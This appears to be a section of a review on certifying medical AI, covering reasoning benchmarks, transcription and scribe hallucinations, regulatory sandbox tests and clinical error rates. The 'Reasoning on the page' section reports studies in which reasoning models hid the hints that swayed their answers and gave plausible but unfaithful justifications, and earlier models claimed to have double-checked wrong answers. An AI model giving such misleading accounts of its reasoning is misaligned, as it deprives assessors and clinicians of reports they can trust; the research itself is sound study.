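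### Alice's brother

In *Alice in Wonderland*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024) told models that Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and asked how many sisters Alice's brother has. Assuming all the children have the same parents, he has Alice's M sisters plus Alice herself, so the answer is M + 1 regardless of the number of brothers. For example, if Alice has four sisters and one brother, the brother has five sisters.

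The team wrote four versions of the Alice question with different small numbers and gave each one to every model at least 30 times. Some prompts just asked for a solution, others told the model to think carefully and double-check, and others allowed only the final number. Most models answered correctly less than 20% of the time, and several never did. GPT-4o did best, at 65%, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 43%.

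These averages combine very different results for different versions of the question. GPT-4 was almost always right when Alice had one sister and four brothers, but almost always wrong when she had four sisters and one brother, although both versions require the same reasoning. Adding the redundant sentence "Alice is female" raised average accuracy.

To find out which step was failing, Nezhurina and colleagues asked how many siblings Alice has, how many brothers her sister has, and how many girls there are in total in similar families. The last question also has the answer M + 1. Models that had scored zero on the original puzzle got nearly all of these right. They could evidently add, and they could infer from "she" that Alice was a girl, but they apparently failed to work out the family relationships from the brother's position.

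The wrong answers often came with confident explanations. Cohere's Command R+ called one of its wrong solutions "clear and unambiguous", and Claude 3 Opus wrote that it had double-checked its logic and found no mistakes. Asking models to reconsider seldom helped. On the harder versions the most common answer was M, so a majority vote over many attempts would have selected the wrong number. The safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested, which withholds an answer when two attempts disagree, would miss many of these errors.

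Command R+ scored zero on the puzzle despite a high score on MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, so a certifier could not have predicted the failure from the benchmark. The puzzle soon became less informative. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released shortly after the puzzle appeared, solved three of the four versions nearly every time, but it did much worse on a similar puzzle. In that one, Alice and Bob are siblings, Alice has three sisters, Bob has six brothers, and the question is how many brothers Alice has. The answer is seven. Nezhurina and colleagues suspected that Anthropic's training data included the original puzzle. A small Llama model that they trained on examples of the original showed the same pattern, which makes their suspicion plausible but doesn't confirm it.

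OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview almost always solved both puzzles and a harder one about cousins. It was less consistent on a puzzle about overlapping circles of colleagues, where its accuracy ranged from below 60% to above 80% depending on a single number in the question.

### Changed numbers and irrelevant clauses

The Alice study used only a few puzzles. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to school mathematics. The team, mostly at Apple, turned 100 questions from the GSM8K benchmark into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. Most of the 25 models scored lower on the new versions. Google's Gemma 2 9B fell from 87% to 79%, but GPT-4o barely changed, from 95.0% to 94.9%. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. One explanation is that some models' training data included the original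 questions.

The statistician Desi Ivanova and colleagues replied that many of these drops could be due to chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues defend their statistical test but concede that the differences are not significant under Ivanova's assumptions.

A second experiment produced much larger drops when the team added a clause that sounded relevant but had no bearing on the answer. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, with five of Sunday's kiwis smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

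| Model | Accuracy with new names and numbers | Accuracy with an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% |

School problems rarely contain useless numbers, so a model trained on them may learn to use every number. A patient's notes contain many numbers that are irrelevant to a given dose, which makes this result more worrying for medicine than the drops in accuracy when numbers were changed. However, all these models are now old. The small models in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* rarely failed on one template of school arithmetic, though it had no irrelevant clauses designed to mislead them.

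### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

By 2025 developers were training models to write out long chains of reasoning, and researchers disagreed about how much this had fixed the models' reasoning errors. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested such models on four puzzles that can be made harder one step at a time. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg as needed and never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, or 31 for five discs and 255 for eight. A simulator checked each move a model proposed.

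The Apple team compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with the ordinary V3. On easy puzzles the ordinary models did as well or better. Reasoning helped at medium difficulty, but beyond a certain puzzle size every model's accuracy fell to about zero. Near that point the reasoning models also began to write shorter chains of reasoning, although they were well below their length limit. Giving them the solution procedure made little difference, which matters for any product meant to follow a clinical protocol.

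The best-known reply is Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which makes three main objections:

- **Impossible puzzles.** In one puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present. With six or more pairs and a boat for three there is no solution, yet Apple marked the models wrong for not finding one. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives the general condition: with N pairs and a boat for k people, the puzzle is solvable only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1.
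- **Output limits.** At about ten tokens per move, a full solution for 13 discs takes some 82,000 tokens, and Apple's limit was 64,000. Lawsen adds that models sometimes stop well before the limit to keep an answer short.
- **The form of the answer.** When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 discs, several models nearly always got it right, though the number of trials was small.

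The Decoder reported that Lawsen wrote the reply largely with Claude Opus and later called it a joke full of errors. But its objection that some puzzles were impossible is correct, and Apple's revised paper drops the river crossings with six or more pairs and the towers of more than 12 discs.

The collapse still occurs after these changes. It begins at around eight discs, where the full solution needs only about 2,550 tokens, and the first illegal move typically comes around move 40. Stopping early to save space would not explain an illegal move. Random sampling of tokens does not explain the collapse either, since R1 also failed at eight discs with the temperature set to zero. Most of the models also failed at river crossings with only three pairs, which take 11 moves.

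The remaining disagreement is about tools. Shojaee and colleagues excluded them to measure the model's own reasoning. A certifier assesses the whole product, including any calculator or program that the model calls, so Lawsen's third objection matters more in certification than in a debate about machine intelligence. A maker can test a dose-calculating program in the usual way, and then only has to show that the model calls it at the right time with the right numbers.

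### Humanity's First Exam

The most thorough recent test is Google's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models without tools on 544 questions that most people find easy. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variants that change details such as names or layout. In one family, the model must list the colours of certain letters in a sign. More than half the questions include an image.

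To be selected, a question had to have caused at least one error in a panel of five to seven earlier models, each of which had four tries. At least three of four people also had to solve the original question with no more than pen and paper. People answered the questions in the final set correctly 91% of the time, typically in about a minute.

The main measure, which the paper calls family pass^4, is the probability that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each. One error in the 16 answers fails the family. The team ran each question six times and calculated the probability from those runs. If a model was right c_j times out of six on question j, its score for the family is

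Π_j C(c_j, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose a model is right six times out of six on three questions and five times out of six on the fourth. It has answered 23 of 24 attempts correctly, or 96%, but its family score is only 5/15, or a third.

| Model | Right on one try | All 16 right | All 16 right, maths and symbols | All 16 right, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
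| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 96.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 46.5% | 4.1% |

The first five models average 97% on one try and 86% under the stricter rule. The scoring counts refusals as failures, which lowers Fable 5.2's score by about 2.5 points. In a medical product, however, a refusal may be safer than a wrong answer.

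### Why repetition matters

A small error rate grows quickly when a product has to be right many times in a row. If every answer has a 97% chance of being correct, independently of the others, the chance of five correct answers in a row is

0.97^5 ≈ 0.86

and the chance of 16 in a row is 0.97^16, or about 0.61. The five best models managed 86% over 16 answers, far better than independence predicts. The reason is that their errors are concentrated on certain questions. A model that misreads the same picture on every try fails one family badly but leaves the others untouched, whereas the same number of errors scattered at random would spoil many families.

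GPT-6.2 Astra is the clearest case of consistency, with hardly any questions that it sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. It was right on 97.8% of single tries, and it would be right four times out of four on 97.5% of questions. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six runs, and the rest came from intermittent errors.

Errors often repeat because their cause is in the question. If keys overlap in a photograph, for example, the same keys are hidden on every try. Different models can also fail on the same question. In one spatial puzzle, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Asking again or asking a second model therefore catches fewer errors than it would if errors were independent. However, an engineer can reproduce a repeatable error and sometimes design around it, which is difficult with an intermittent one.

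A model that failed one version of a question was only slightly more likely to fail reworded versions, and the correlation between versions was 0.09 to 0.20 for the 12 best models. This low correlation makes rewording a useful way to get more tests. With a correlation of ρ, m versions of a question carry as much information as m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent tests. If these correlations held for a medical product, 3,000 tests made from 300 questions in ten versions each would be worth roughly 1,100 to 1,700 independent ones. They may not hold, because the questions in this benchmark were not a random sample.

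### Where the remaining errors are

Mistakes in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues analysed. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path in an image and miscounting objects. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the tested models, sorted the errors by cause, but sorting them with a second model, Gemini 4 Carbon, gave almost the same share. People found the visual questions easiest and did worst on mathematics and logic, the reverse of the models' pattern.

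When the team raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its consistency on mathematical and symbolic tasks rose from 55% to 98%, but on visual tasks only from 67% to 70%. A dosing assistant could therefore benefit a good deal from longer reasoning if it receives typed numbers, but probably not if it reads the dial of an insulin pen from a photograph.

Some older weaknesses persist on a smaller scale. In 8% of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or missed a changed detail in a well-known puzzle and solved the original version. Mistakes in simple text procedures were rare, and the smallest models made 111 of the 132.

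### Clinical arithmetic

Puzzle results are weak evidence of whether a model can calculate a patient's stroke risk. Khandekar, Jin and colleagues (2024), at the US National Institutes of Health and several universities, built *MedCalc-Bench* to test such calculations. According to *Medmarks* (2026), it has 1,100 questions, 20 for each of 55 medical calculators, and each question contains a patient note and asks for one value. Some calculators apply a formula, such as the one for estimating a due date. Others add up points, such as HAS-BLED, which scores the risk of bleeding. The model has to find the relevant details in the note, recall the rule and do the arithmetic.

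Much of the difficulty of MedCalc-Bench was in remembering formulas, which a product can look up. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, reports that models answering directly had levelled off at around 35% on a corrected version of the benchmark, and that the best specially trained system reached 74%. But when Krohn-Grimberghe put the calculator's rules in the prompt, the accuracy of two Chinese models, GLM-4.6V and GLM-4.7, rose from about 52% to between 81% and 85% without further training.

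The audit also found more than 20 errors in the benchmark's calculators. Krohn-Grimberghe used GPT-5.2-Thinking, which OpenAI has since replaced, and put the highest attainable score at 95% to 97%, because most of the remaining mismatches came from wrong or ambiguous reference answers. This limits the benchmark's use in certification. With a perfect answer key, 1,100 correct answers in a row would put the error rate below about 1 in 370. If a few per cent of the reference answers are doubtful, however, the benchmark cannot distinguish a model that errs once in 100 cases from one that errs once in 1,000. *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env* (2025) covers a wider range, with more than 700 calculation tasks, but any larger set needs equally careful checking.

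### Reasoning on the page

Current models write out their steps, but those steps may not be what produced the answer, so an assessor who reads them may not be able to tell whether a model reached its answer for good reasons. Nezhurina and colleagues had already found correct answers to the Alice question that resulted from several mistakes cancelling out, and they had to read responses by hand to exclude these answers.

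In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether reasoning models disclose what influenced their answers. They gave the models multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions again with a hint that pointed to a particular answer, such as a note in the question's metadata. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the change, so the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. In the other cases the written reasoning justified the answer in a different way.

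Iván Arcuschin and colleagues found a similar problem in 2025 without planting hints. They asked models paired questions, such as whether one place is further south than another and then the reverse. Models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. GPT-4o-mini showed this kind of inconsistency in 13% of pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning in 0.04%. The rate therefore depends heavily on the model and the test.

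In the 2026 results of Kelly and colleagues, 42 of the 132 slips on simple text procedures occurred in responses that worked out the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer, so an assessor who read only the steps would have passed all 42.

Written reasoning is still useful when someone can check it independently. If a model writes out a dose calculation, a calculator can confirm the sum regardless of how the model arrived at it. A visible mistake is also a good reason to reject an answer. But a sensible paragraph about kidney function doesn't establish that kidney function affected the recommended dose. To find that out, an assessor has to change the kidney result in the input, leave everything else the same, and see whether the dose changes as it should. (Diagnosis involves further difficulties, because the right answer is often uncertain.)

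### Does "lack of elementary reasoning" still fit?

The phrase was a fair description of most models in 2024, but it no longer fits the leading ones. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3% on the mathematical and symbolic families of Humanity's First Exam under the 16-answer rule. "Unreliable visual perception, with occasional slips in text" would be more accurate. Many cheaper models do much worse, and a maker may well choose one to save money or to run it on its own servers.

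The improvement removes a reason for certifiers to reject text-based products in advance, but they still need other evidence to approve one. The benchmark has only 40 mathematical and symbolic families, so even a model with a perfect score could still fail about 7% of similar families. Its questions are also unusually likely to cause errors, so the failure rate in ordinary use could be much lower. A maker has to measure that rate on the inputs its own product will receive.

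## Invented sentences in medical transcripts and notes

Doctors often use language models to write up consultations, a task that needs no calculation. An AI scribe records the conversation, transcribes it, and uses a language model to condense the transcript into a draft note, which the clinician corrects and signs. Errors can enter during either transcription or condensing. While the recording exists, an assessor can compare every sentence of the note with what people said, so faithfulness errors are easier to count here than in most medical uses.

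### Whisper in 2023

OpenAI released the speech recogniser Whisper in September 2022. For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short recordings through it in April and May 2023. The recordings came from AphasiaBank, a research archive of interviews with a control group and with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The speakers retold fairy tales, described pictures or talked about their lives.

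The team transcribed each recording twice and looked for passages that differed between the two runs and made the transcript longer than the human transcript. In one recording the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". The first run added a description of softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the second added instructions for dipping sticks in egg wash. Manual review confirmed invented text in 187 recordings, or 1.4%. This is a minimum, because the method misses invented text that was the same in both runs.

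Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the faulty transcripts harmful. Some contained violence or sexual innuendo, some made up names, relationships or illnesses, and others included phrases typical of online videos, such as "Thank you for watching!" Invented illnesses and treatments matter most in a medical record. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) quotes a transcript in which a speaker mentions a serious viral infection and Whisper adds that the speaker took "Hyperactivated Antibiotics".

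Pauses made inventions more likely. Stretches without speech took up 41% of the average recording in the aphasia group and 15% in the control group, and the rates of invented text were 1.7% and 1.2%, respectively. In a regression on the 2023 data, a larger share of silence or background noise raised the odds of an invention, while aphasia had no clear effect after controlling for pauses. A likely reason is that Whisper, like a chatbot, predicts text token by token, so it can keep producing likely text even when the audio contains no words to guide it.

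### Speech recognition since then

Later versions of Whisper improved quickly. When Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 faulty recordings in December 2023, 12 still produced invented text. Five competing services invented nothing on the same recordings, and the team concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. The comparison favoured the competitors, since the team had chosen recordings on which Whisper had already failed. But Mei and colleagues, who used a different set of recordings from the same archive, also found invented text only in Whisper's transcripts, at a rate of at least 0.9%. Of the 56 cases they confirmed, 53 involved speakers with aphasia.

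Whisper's rivals do less well in tests on audio without speech. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that several newer recognisers, including Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR, wrote text for at least 25% of files that contained only noise. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) measured a rate of 87% for Whisper's large-v3 model and reduced it to 27% by adjusting the model's internal activations. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier test of the same model in which the rate was 40%, so the rate depends on the choice of clips. These figures are not error rates for consultations, which are mostly speech, but consultations do go quiet while the doctor examines the patient or types.

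Salama (2025), in *Updates for developers building with voice*, reports that a newer OpenAI model produced about 90% fewer hallucinations than Whisper v2 in the company's own test with noise and silence. According to OpenAI's *Speech to text*, the company will withdraw Whisper from its paid service on 26 February 2027. The replacement, GPT-Transcribe, accepts a list of words that may occur in the recording, so the maker of a medical scribe can supply drug names to improve their spelling. The list could also put words in the transcript that nobody said, and in *Migrate from Whisper to GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe* (2026), OpenAI tells developers to check for this error.

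People could also keep using Whisper even if OpenAI withdrew it, because OpenAI published the model and anyone can run a copy. According to a 2024 Associated Press investigation cited by Mei and colleagues, a Whisper-based tool from the company Nabla had already transcribed more than 7 million doctor visits.

### From sentence rates to whole notes

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) studied the second step, from transcript to note, in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They generated notes with 18 combinations of model, prompt and workflow, and clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences for hallucinations and omissions. Errors that could affect diagnosis or management counted as major, and the rest as minor.

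Asgari and colleagues found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, 44% of the hallucinations were major. In an earlier preprint, Asgari and colleagues all list their affiliation as Tortus AI, a London company that sells an AI scribe.

A rate of 1.47% sounds low, but a clinician signs whole notes. If each sentence has probability q of containing an error, independently of the others, the probability that a note of n sentences contains at least one is

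1 − (1 − q)^n

For major hallucinations, q is 44% of 1.47%, or about 0.65%.

| Sentences in the note | At least one hallucination | At least one major hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14% | 6% |
| 25 | 31% | 15% |
| 50 | 52% | 28% |

Errors probably cluster in difficult consultations, so fewer notes would contain an error and some would contain several. The table also averages over all 18 configurations, including poor ones. Asgari and colleagues report that better prompts and workflows reduced the rate of major errors below published rates for human-written notes.

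*Prompt Architecture as a High-Impact Design Factor in Expert-Rated Clinical Documentation Quality* compares hallucination rates under different prompt designs in inpatient rehabilitation reports. When the model wrote each section of the report from a separate prompt, 7 of 488 phrases (1.4%) were hallucinations. When it wrote the whole report from a single prompt, 16 of 252 (6.3%) were. The remaining 450 phrases, which came from other prompts, contained 84 hallucinations (about 19%). The samples are small, and the two main reviewers agreed only moderately on the quality of the reports.

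Results from one product are a poor guide to another's. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting such studies, gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6% for published hallucination rates in medical summaries. The lower end matches Asgari and colleagues' figure. The checklist also cites a review of 30 summarisation studies, two of which tested the model on data from outside institutions and one of which analysed the risk to patients.

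### Scribes in the clinic

Clinics have adopted AI scribes because they save time. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, Dutch cardiologists measured about 30% less documentation time per visit in a first evaluation and found it easier to keep eye contact with patients. However, the scribe transcribed the heart drug nebivolol as a Dutch sentence meaning "patient reports no fun". That error is easy to spot, but another draft advised a patient who had only described a past cancer to continue chemotherapy, and a hurried reader could take this for the cardiologist's own advice.

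*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a field study from July and August 2024 in which 31 physicians in several specialties used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of them with a survey. They reported hallucinations in 11.5% of the assessed notes and omissions in 18%. Hallucinations that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected appeared in 2.5%.

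The 11.5% figure is well below the 31% in the table for a 25-sentence note. The product may have been better than the average configuration that Asgari and colleagues tested, or its errors may have clustered in a few notes. Busy physicians may also have overlooked errors that a paid annotator would find.

Staff surveys measure how many users have ever noticed the problem. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* describes an outpatient trial in which 47% of staff who answered a survey had seen hallucinations, and a fifth of those said they were frequent. The invented details included medications, drug allergies and blood pressure readings that nobody had discussed. Some clinicians also complained about emphasis. One said that the scribe focused on the more minor of several problems, which a count of unsupported sentences would not detect.

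Severity varies with the type of error. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* reports a Japanese hospital's trial of AI-assisted discharge summaries, in which 10 of 19 hallucinations were major by Asgari and colleagues' rule. Five of the six fabrications were major, compared with five of the 12 errors of context. Wrongly negating a fact can be just as dangerous. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe that also receives video, using simulated medication histories. The scribe got 46 of 2,160 items wrong, about 2%, and one of those errors recorded a patient with a prawn allergy as having no known allergies.

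### A software check on the note

The maker of an AI scribe can add a second program that compares the draft with the transcript before the clinician sees it. Tortus AI tested such a check on its scribe, TORTUS, in the AI Airlock, a programme in which the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) explores with companies how to regulate AI devices. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) gives the results. The agency helped choose the questions and advised on methods, but the developers ran and analysed all the tests and wrote the case studies themselves, and their conclusions are not MHRA policy.

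TORTUS's check, called the Shell, splits a note into short passages and looks for support for each one in the transcript and in anything the clinician has typed. It removes or rewrites unsupported passages, then checks the rewritten ones. A separate guardrail screens the clinician's typed text for instructions outside the product's purpose, such as a request for a diagnosis.

The company also used GPT-5.2 to judge whether each unsupported passage could affect a diagnosis, prescription or other clinical decision. It calls such passages "drift" because they move the product from keeping records towards advising on care. One note stated that a patient had no known exposure to asbestos at work. Nobody had established this, and the statement could lead a doctor to rule out an occupational lung disease.

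| Consultations | Safeguards | Unsupported passages | Passages with drift | Notes with drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Off | 2.1% | 2.2% | 56% |
| Simulated | On | 0.2% | 0.3% | 10% |
| Real | Off | 3.0% | 2.9% | 39% |
| Real | On | 1.1% | 1.2% | 20% |

In real consultations, the Shell accounted for the improvement, and the guardrail had no significant effect. The guardrail helped in the simulations because the company had inserted awkward or improper instructions into every consultation, and real users seldom give such instructions.

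The drift figures need some caution because the drift rate nearly equals the rate of unsupported passages in every row, even though drift includes only those unsupported passages that could influence care. Where the drift rate is slightly higher, the difference must come from the samples or the calculation. GPT-5.2 evidently classed almost every unsupported passage as drift, whereas the clinicians who worked with Asgari and colleagues classed fewer than half of hallucinations as major. Either TORTUS's errors are unusually serious or GPT-5.2 is too strict a judge, so the share of notes with a clinically important error may be well below 20%.

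The figures for unsupported passages miss errors in the transcript itself, because the Shell assumes the transcript is correct. If the speech recogniser invents a sentence about antibiotics and the note repeats it, the Shell will count it as supported. The published measure doesn't count omissions either. A full test would compare the note with the audio, but TORTUS does not routinely store recordings or transcripts. Participants in an Airlock workshop suggested that clinics may need to keep the audio as legal evidence. That would also make audits possible, but it would reduce patients' privacy.

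### The clinician who reads and signs

Every scribe described here relies on a clinician to correct the draft. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* describes a typical case, in which clinicians in one medical group audited random samples of their own notes and considered the scribe safe as long as someone reviewed each note before filing it. The scribe's safety therefore depends on how many errors the review catches. A self-audit cannot establish this, because clinicians who overlooked an error the first time are likely to overlook it again.

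Researchers can measure how often clinicians catch errors by planting some. Joshua Biro and colleagues did this in 2025 with a related task, reviewing AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Twenty primary care doctors worked through a simulated inbox in which four drafts contained errors. On average they missed about two thirds of the errors, and they sent more than a third of the faulty drafts without any edits. If clinicians missed major hallucinations in scribe notes at the same rate, about one signed note in ten would still contain one, assuming notes of 25 sentences and Asgari and colleagues' error rate. Clinicians may catch more errors in scribe notes because they can compare the draft with their memory of the conversation. Memory helps less if they sign the day's notes in the evening, and an omission leaves no wrong text for them to notice.

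Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output despite contrary evidence. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured it in 2023 with 27 radiologists, who read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. The least experienced readers chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced readers dropped from 82% to 46%. Reading an image is a different task from checking a note, but the result is a reason not to assume that expertise protects the reviewer.

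Makers have looked for signs of over-reliance that they can monitor in daily use. NHS England took part in the Airlock with Safe Summarisation, a tool that condenses the notes from a hospital stay. It planned to test whether clinicians were relying on the tool too much, but dropped the test for lack of time and users. A related project tracked how much clinicians changed each draft before accepting it. A decline in editing can mean that reviewers are tired or that the drafts have improved, as the MHRA report acknowledges. Planting a known error in an occasional draft, and removing it before filing, would distinguish between the two explanations. It would also give the maker the evidence that ISO 14971 requires before it counts review as a risk control.

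### When a scribe is a medical device

NHS England's 2025 guidance on scribes distinguishes plain transcription from summarising with generative AI, and says that summarising would probably make the product a medical device. TORTUS is on the market as a Class I device, the lowest class, and the company says most UK scribes are too. Makers of Class I devices certify their own products. No approved body, the British counterpart of a notified body, reviews the evidence before sale or checks how the maker monitors errors afterwards. NHS England intends to take the same route with Safe Summarisation.

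A product's class depends on its intended purpose, not on how often it errs. The MHRA report treats hallucinations and omissions as safety risks for the maker to control. A higher class becomes likely when the maker deliberately adds output with a medical purpose, such as output that clinicians are meant to use as the main basis for a decision. Scribe makers are considering features that could move their products into a higher class, such as suggesting diagnoses or ordering tests, but the Airlock workshop did not agree on exactly where the boundary is.

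TORTUS argues that the intended purpose may be too narrow a test, because in its drift results a Class I product produced text that could influence diagnosis and treatment. The argument has some merit, since an invented allergy harms a patient whether or not the maker planned it. But if accidental errors decided the class, a worse scribe would count as a more advanced device. A limit on the error rate within each class would address the problem more directly. TORTUS also has a commercial interest in recommending that all scribes have a system for reducing hallucinations, because it already has one.

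The digital health company Numan used the Airlock to examine Nu, a chatbot that coaches people on a weight-loss programme. Numan regards Nu as a wellbeing product. Workshop participants were most concerned about a possible future version that interprets users' blood tests. They thought a disclaimer would probably not keep that version outside medical device law if its functions encouraged people to rely on it for health advice.

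In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed several kinds of software from the legal definition of a device. These include administrative software, and software for keeping patient records if it is not meant to interpret or analyse them for diagnosis or treatment. Scribe makers generally rely on these exemptions to sell their products without FDA review. The exemptions fit a summary that repeats the doctor's stated diagnosis fairly well, but not a scribe that proposes its own. Such a scribe would have to qualify under a separate exemption for decision support, which requires, among other things, that the clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation. Summarising falls somewhere in between, because deciding what to leave out of a note involves some judgement about what matters medically.

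### Changing the model behind the notes

In Safe Summarisation, a language model first copies relevant quotations from a patient's notes, and ordinary software checks that each quotation matches the original text. The model then writes a summary from the quotations. The matching step is deterministic and catches invented quotations, but it can't show whether the summary represents them fairly. To assess fairness, NHS England used a language model as a judge, along with 49 questions based on what clinicians expect a good summary to answer.

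An Airlock test replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and compared their scores on synthetic patient notes. The new summaries were more complete and more concise but harder to read, apparently because they packed in more information. Human reviewers still had to decide whether the change was an improvement.

In another test, NHS England added a made-up disease to the notes halfway through a simulated month to see whether its monitoring would raise an alarm. The scores did not change, partly because the summarising model inferred what it needed from the surrounding text, and partly because the judge had no more information about the disease than the summariser did. The completeness score fell only after the team removed the symptoms and other details. The team concluded that monitoring the incoming notes and acting quickly on users' complaints would work better than relying on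 the judge.

NHS England had designed these tests around a predetermined change control plan. The UK is now writing such plans into law, but the provisions apply only to devices that an approved body oversees. The maker of a Class I scribe can draw up a plan voluntarily, but no outside body has to approve it before the maker replaces the model.

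## Clinical questions, planted falsehoods and diagnosis

Unlike a scribe's note, an answer to a medical question cannot be checked against a recording, and experts sometimes disagree about the right answer. On difficult written cases, the best AI systems now diagnose more accurately than generalist doctors. But measured error rates for individual models on medical questions still range from zero to 100%, depending on what the question contains, who asks it and what counts as an error.

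### Error rates of recent models

Ordinary patient questions produce some of the lowest error rates. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* graded 150 answers from each of three chatbots to questions about respiratory illness. It found major factual errors in 2.7% of ChatGPT-5.5's answers, 5.3% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's and 7.3% of Grok 4.1's. In *Benchmarking publicly accessible large language models for English-language patient-facing acute pancreatitis information*, none of GPT-5.4 Thinking's 24 answers contained a hallucination, while nine of DeepSeek-V3.2's 24 did. With only 24 answers, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on GPT-5.4 Thinking's hallucination rate at about 12%.

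Models do worse on tasks that depend on recalling exact names. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* tested citations on neurological intensive care and found fabrications in 27% of GPT-5.3's outputs and 50% of Grok-4's. The older DeepSeek-V3 had a rate of 8%, so newer models are not always safer. In *RxScribe Bench* (2026), which tested models on reading Indian prescriptions, GPT-5.6 made up about three entries per run and Claude Opus 5 nearly four. Most fabrications about medicines concerned the generic name, which the prescriptions never show, so the model has to infer it.

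In NOHARM, a study led from Stanford, Harvard's hospitals and the University of California, San Francisco, physicians judged what could happen if someone followed the models' medical advice. In its latest results, on 100 clinical cases, the share of answers with the potential for severe harm ranged from 8.9% for GPT-5.5 to 24.5% for Llama 4 Maverick (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026, *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them*).

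In the first version of the NOHARM paper, from December 2025, about three quarters of the errors were omissions. A model might fail to recommend an urgent scan, for example. An omission is not a hallucination, and a program that checks an answer sentence by sentence will not find it. A developer could therefore remove every invented fact from a product without fixing most of the dangerous advice.

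### Invented terms in the question

The highest error rates come from questions that contain a falsehood. In May and June 2026, Allaf and Ozcan put 100 orthodontic questions to Claude Opus 4.5 and four older models, including GPT-4o (*Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, 2026). Forty-five of the questions mentioned something that does not exist, such as a made-up bracket system or treatment protocol.

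Of the 500 answers, 89.8% contained a hallucination, but only 13.0% contained an error that could change a patient's treatment. Most of the others had faulty or unverifiable citations. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in 73% of its answers and Llama 3.3 in 100%, but all five models made errors that could affect treatment in between 10% and 16% of their answers.

Those serious errors appeared in 26.7% of answers to questions with an invented element and 1.8% of the other answers. Part of this contrast comes from the coding rules, because an answer could count as describing a fabricated protocol only if the question had mentioned something fictitious. Allaf and Ozcan also set the boundaries between severity levels themselves. The gap between all hallucinations and serious ones narrowed to about twofold under other boundaries, but it never disappeared.

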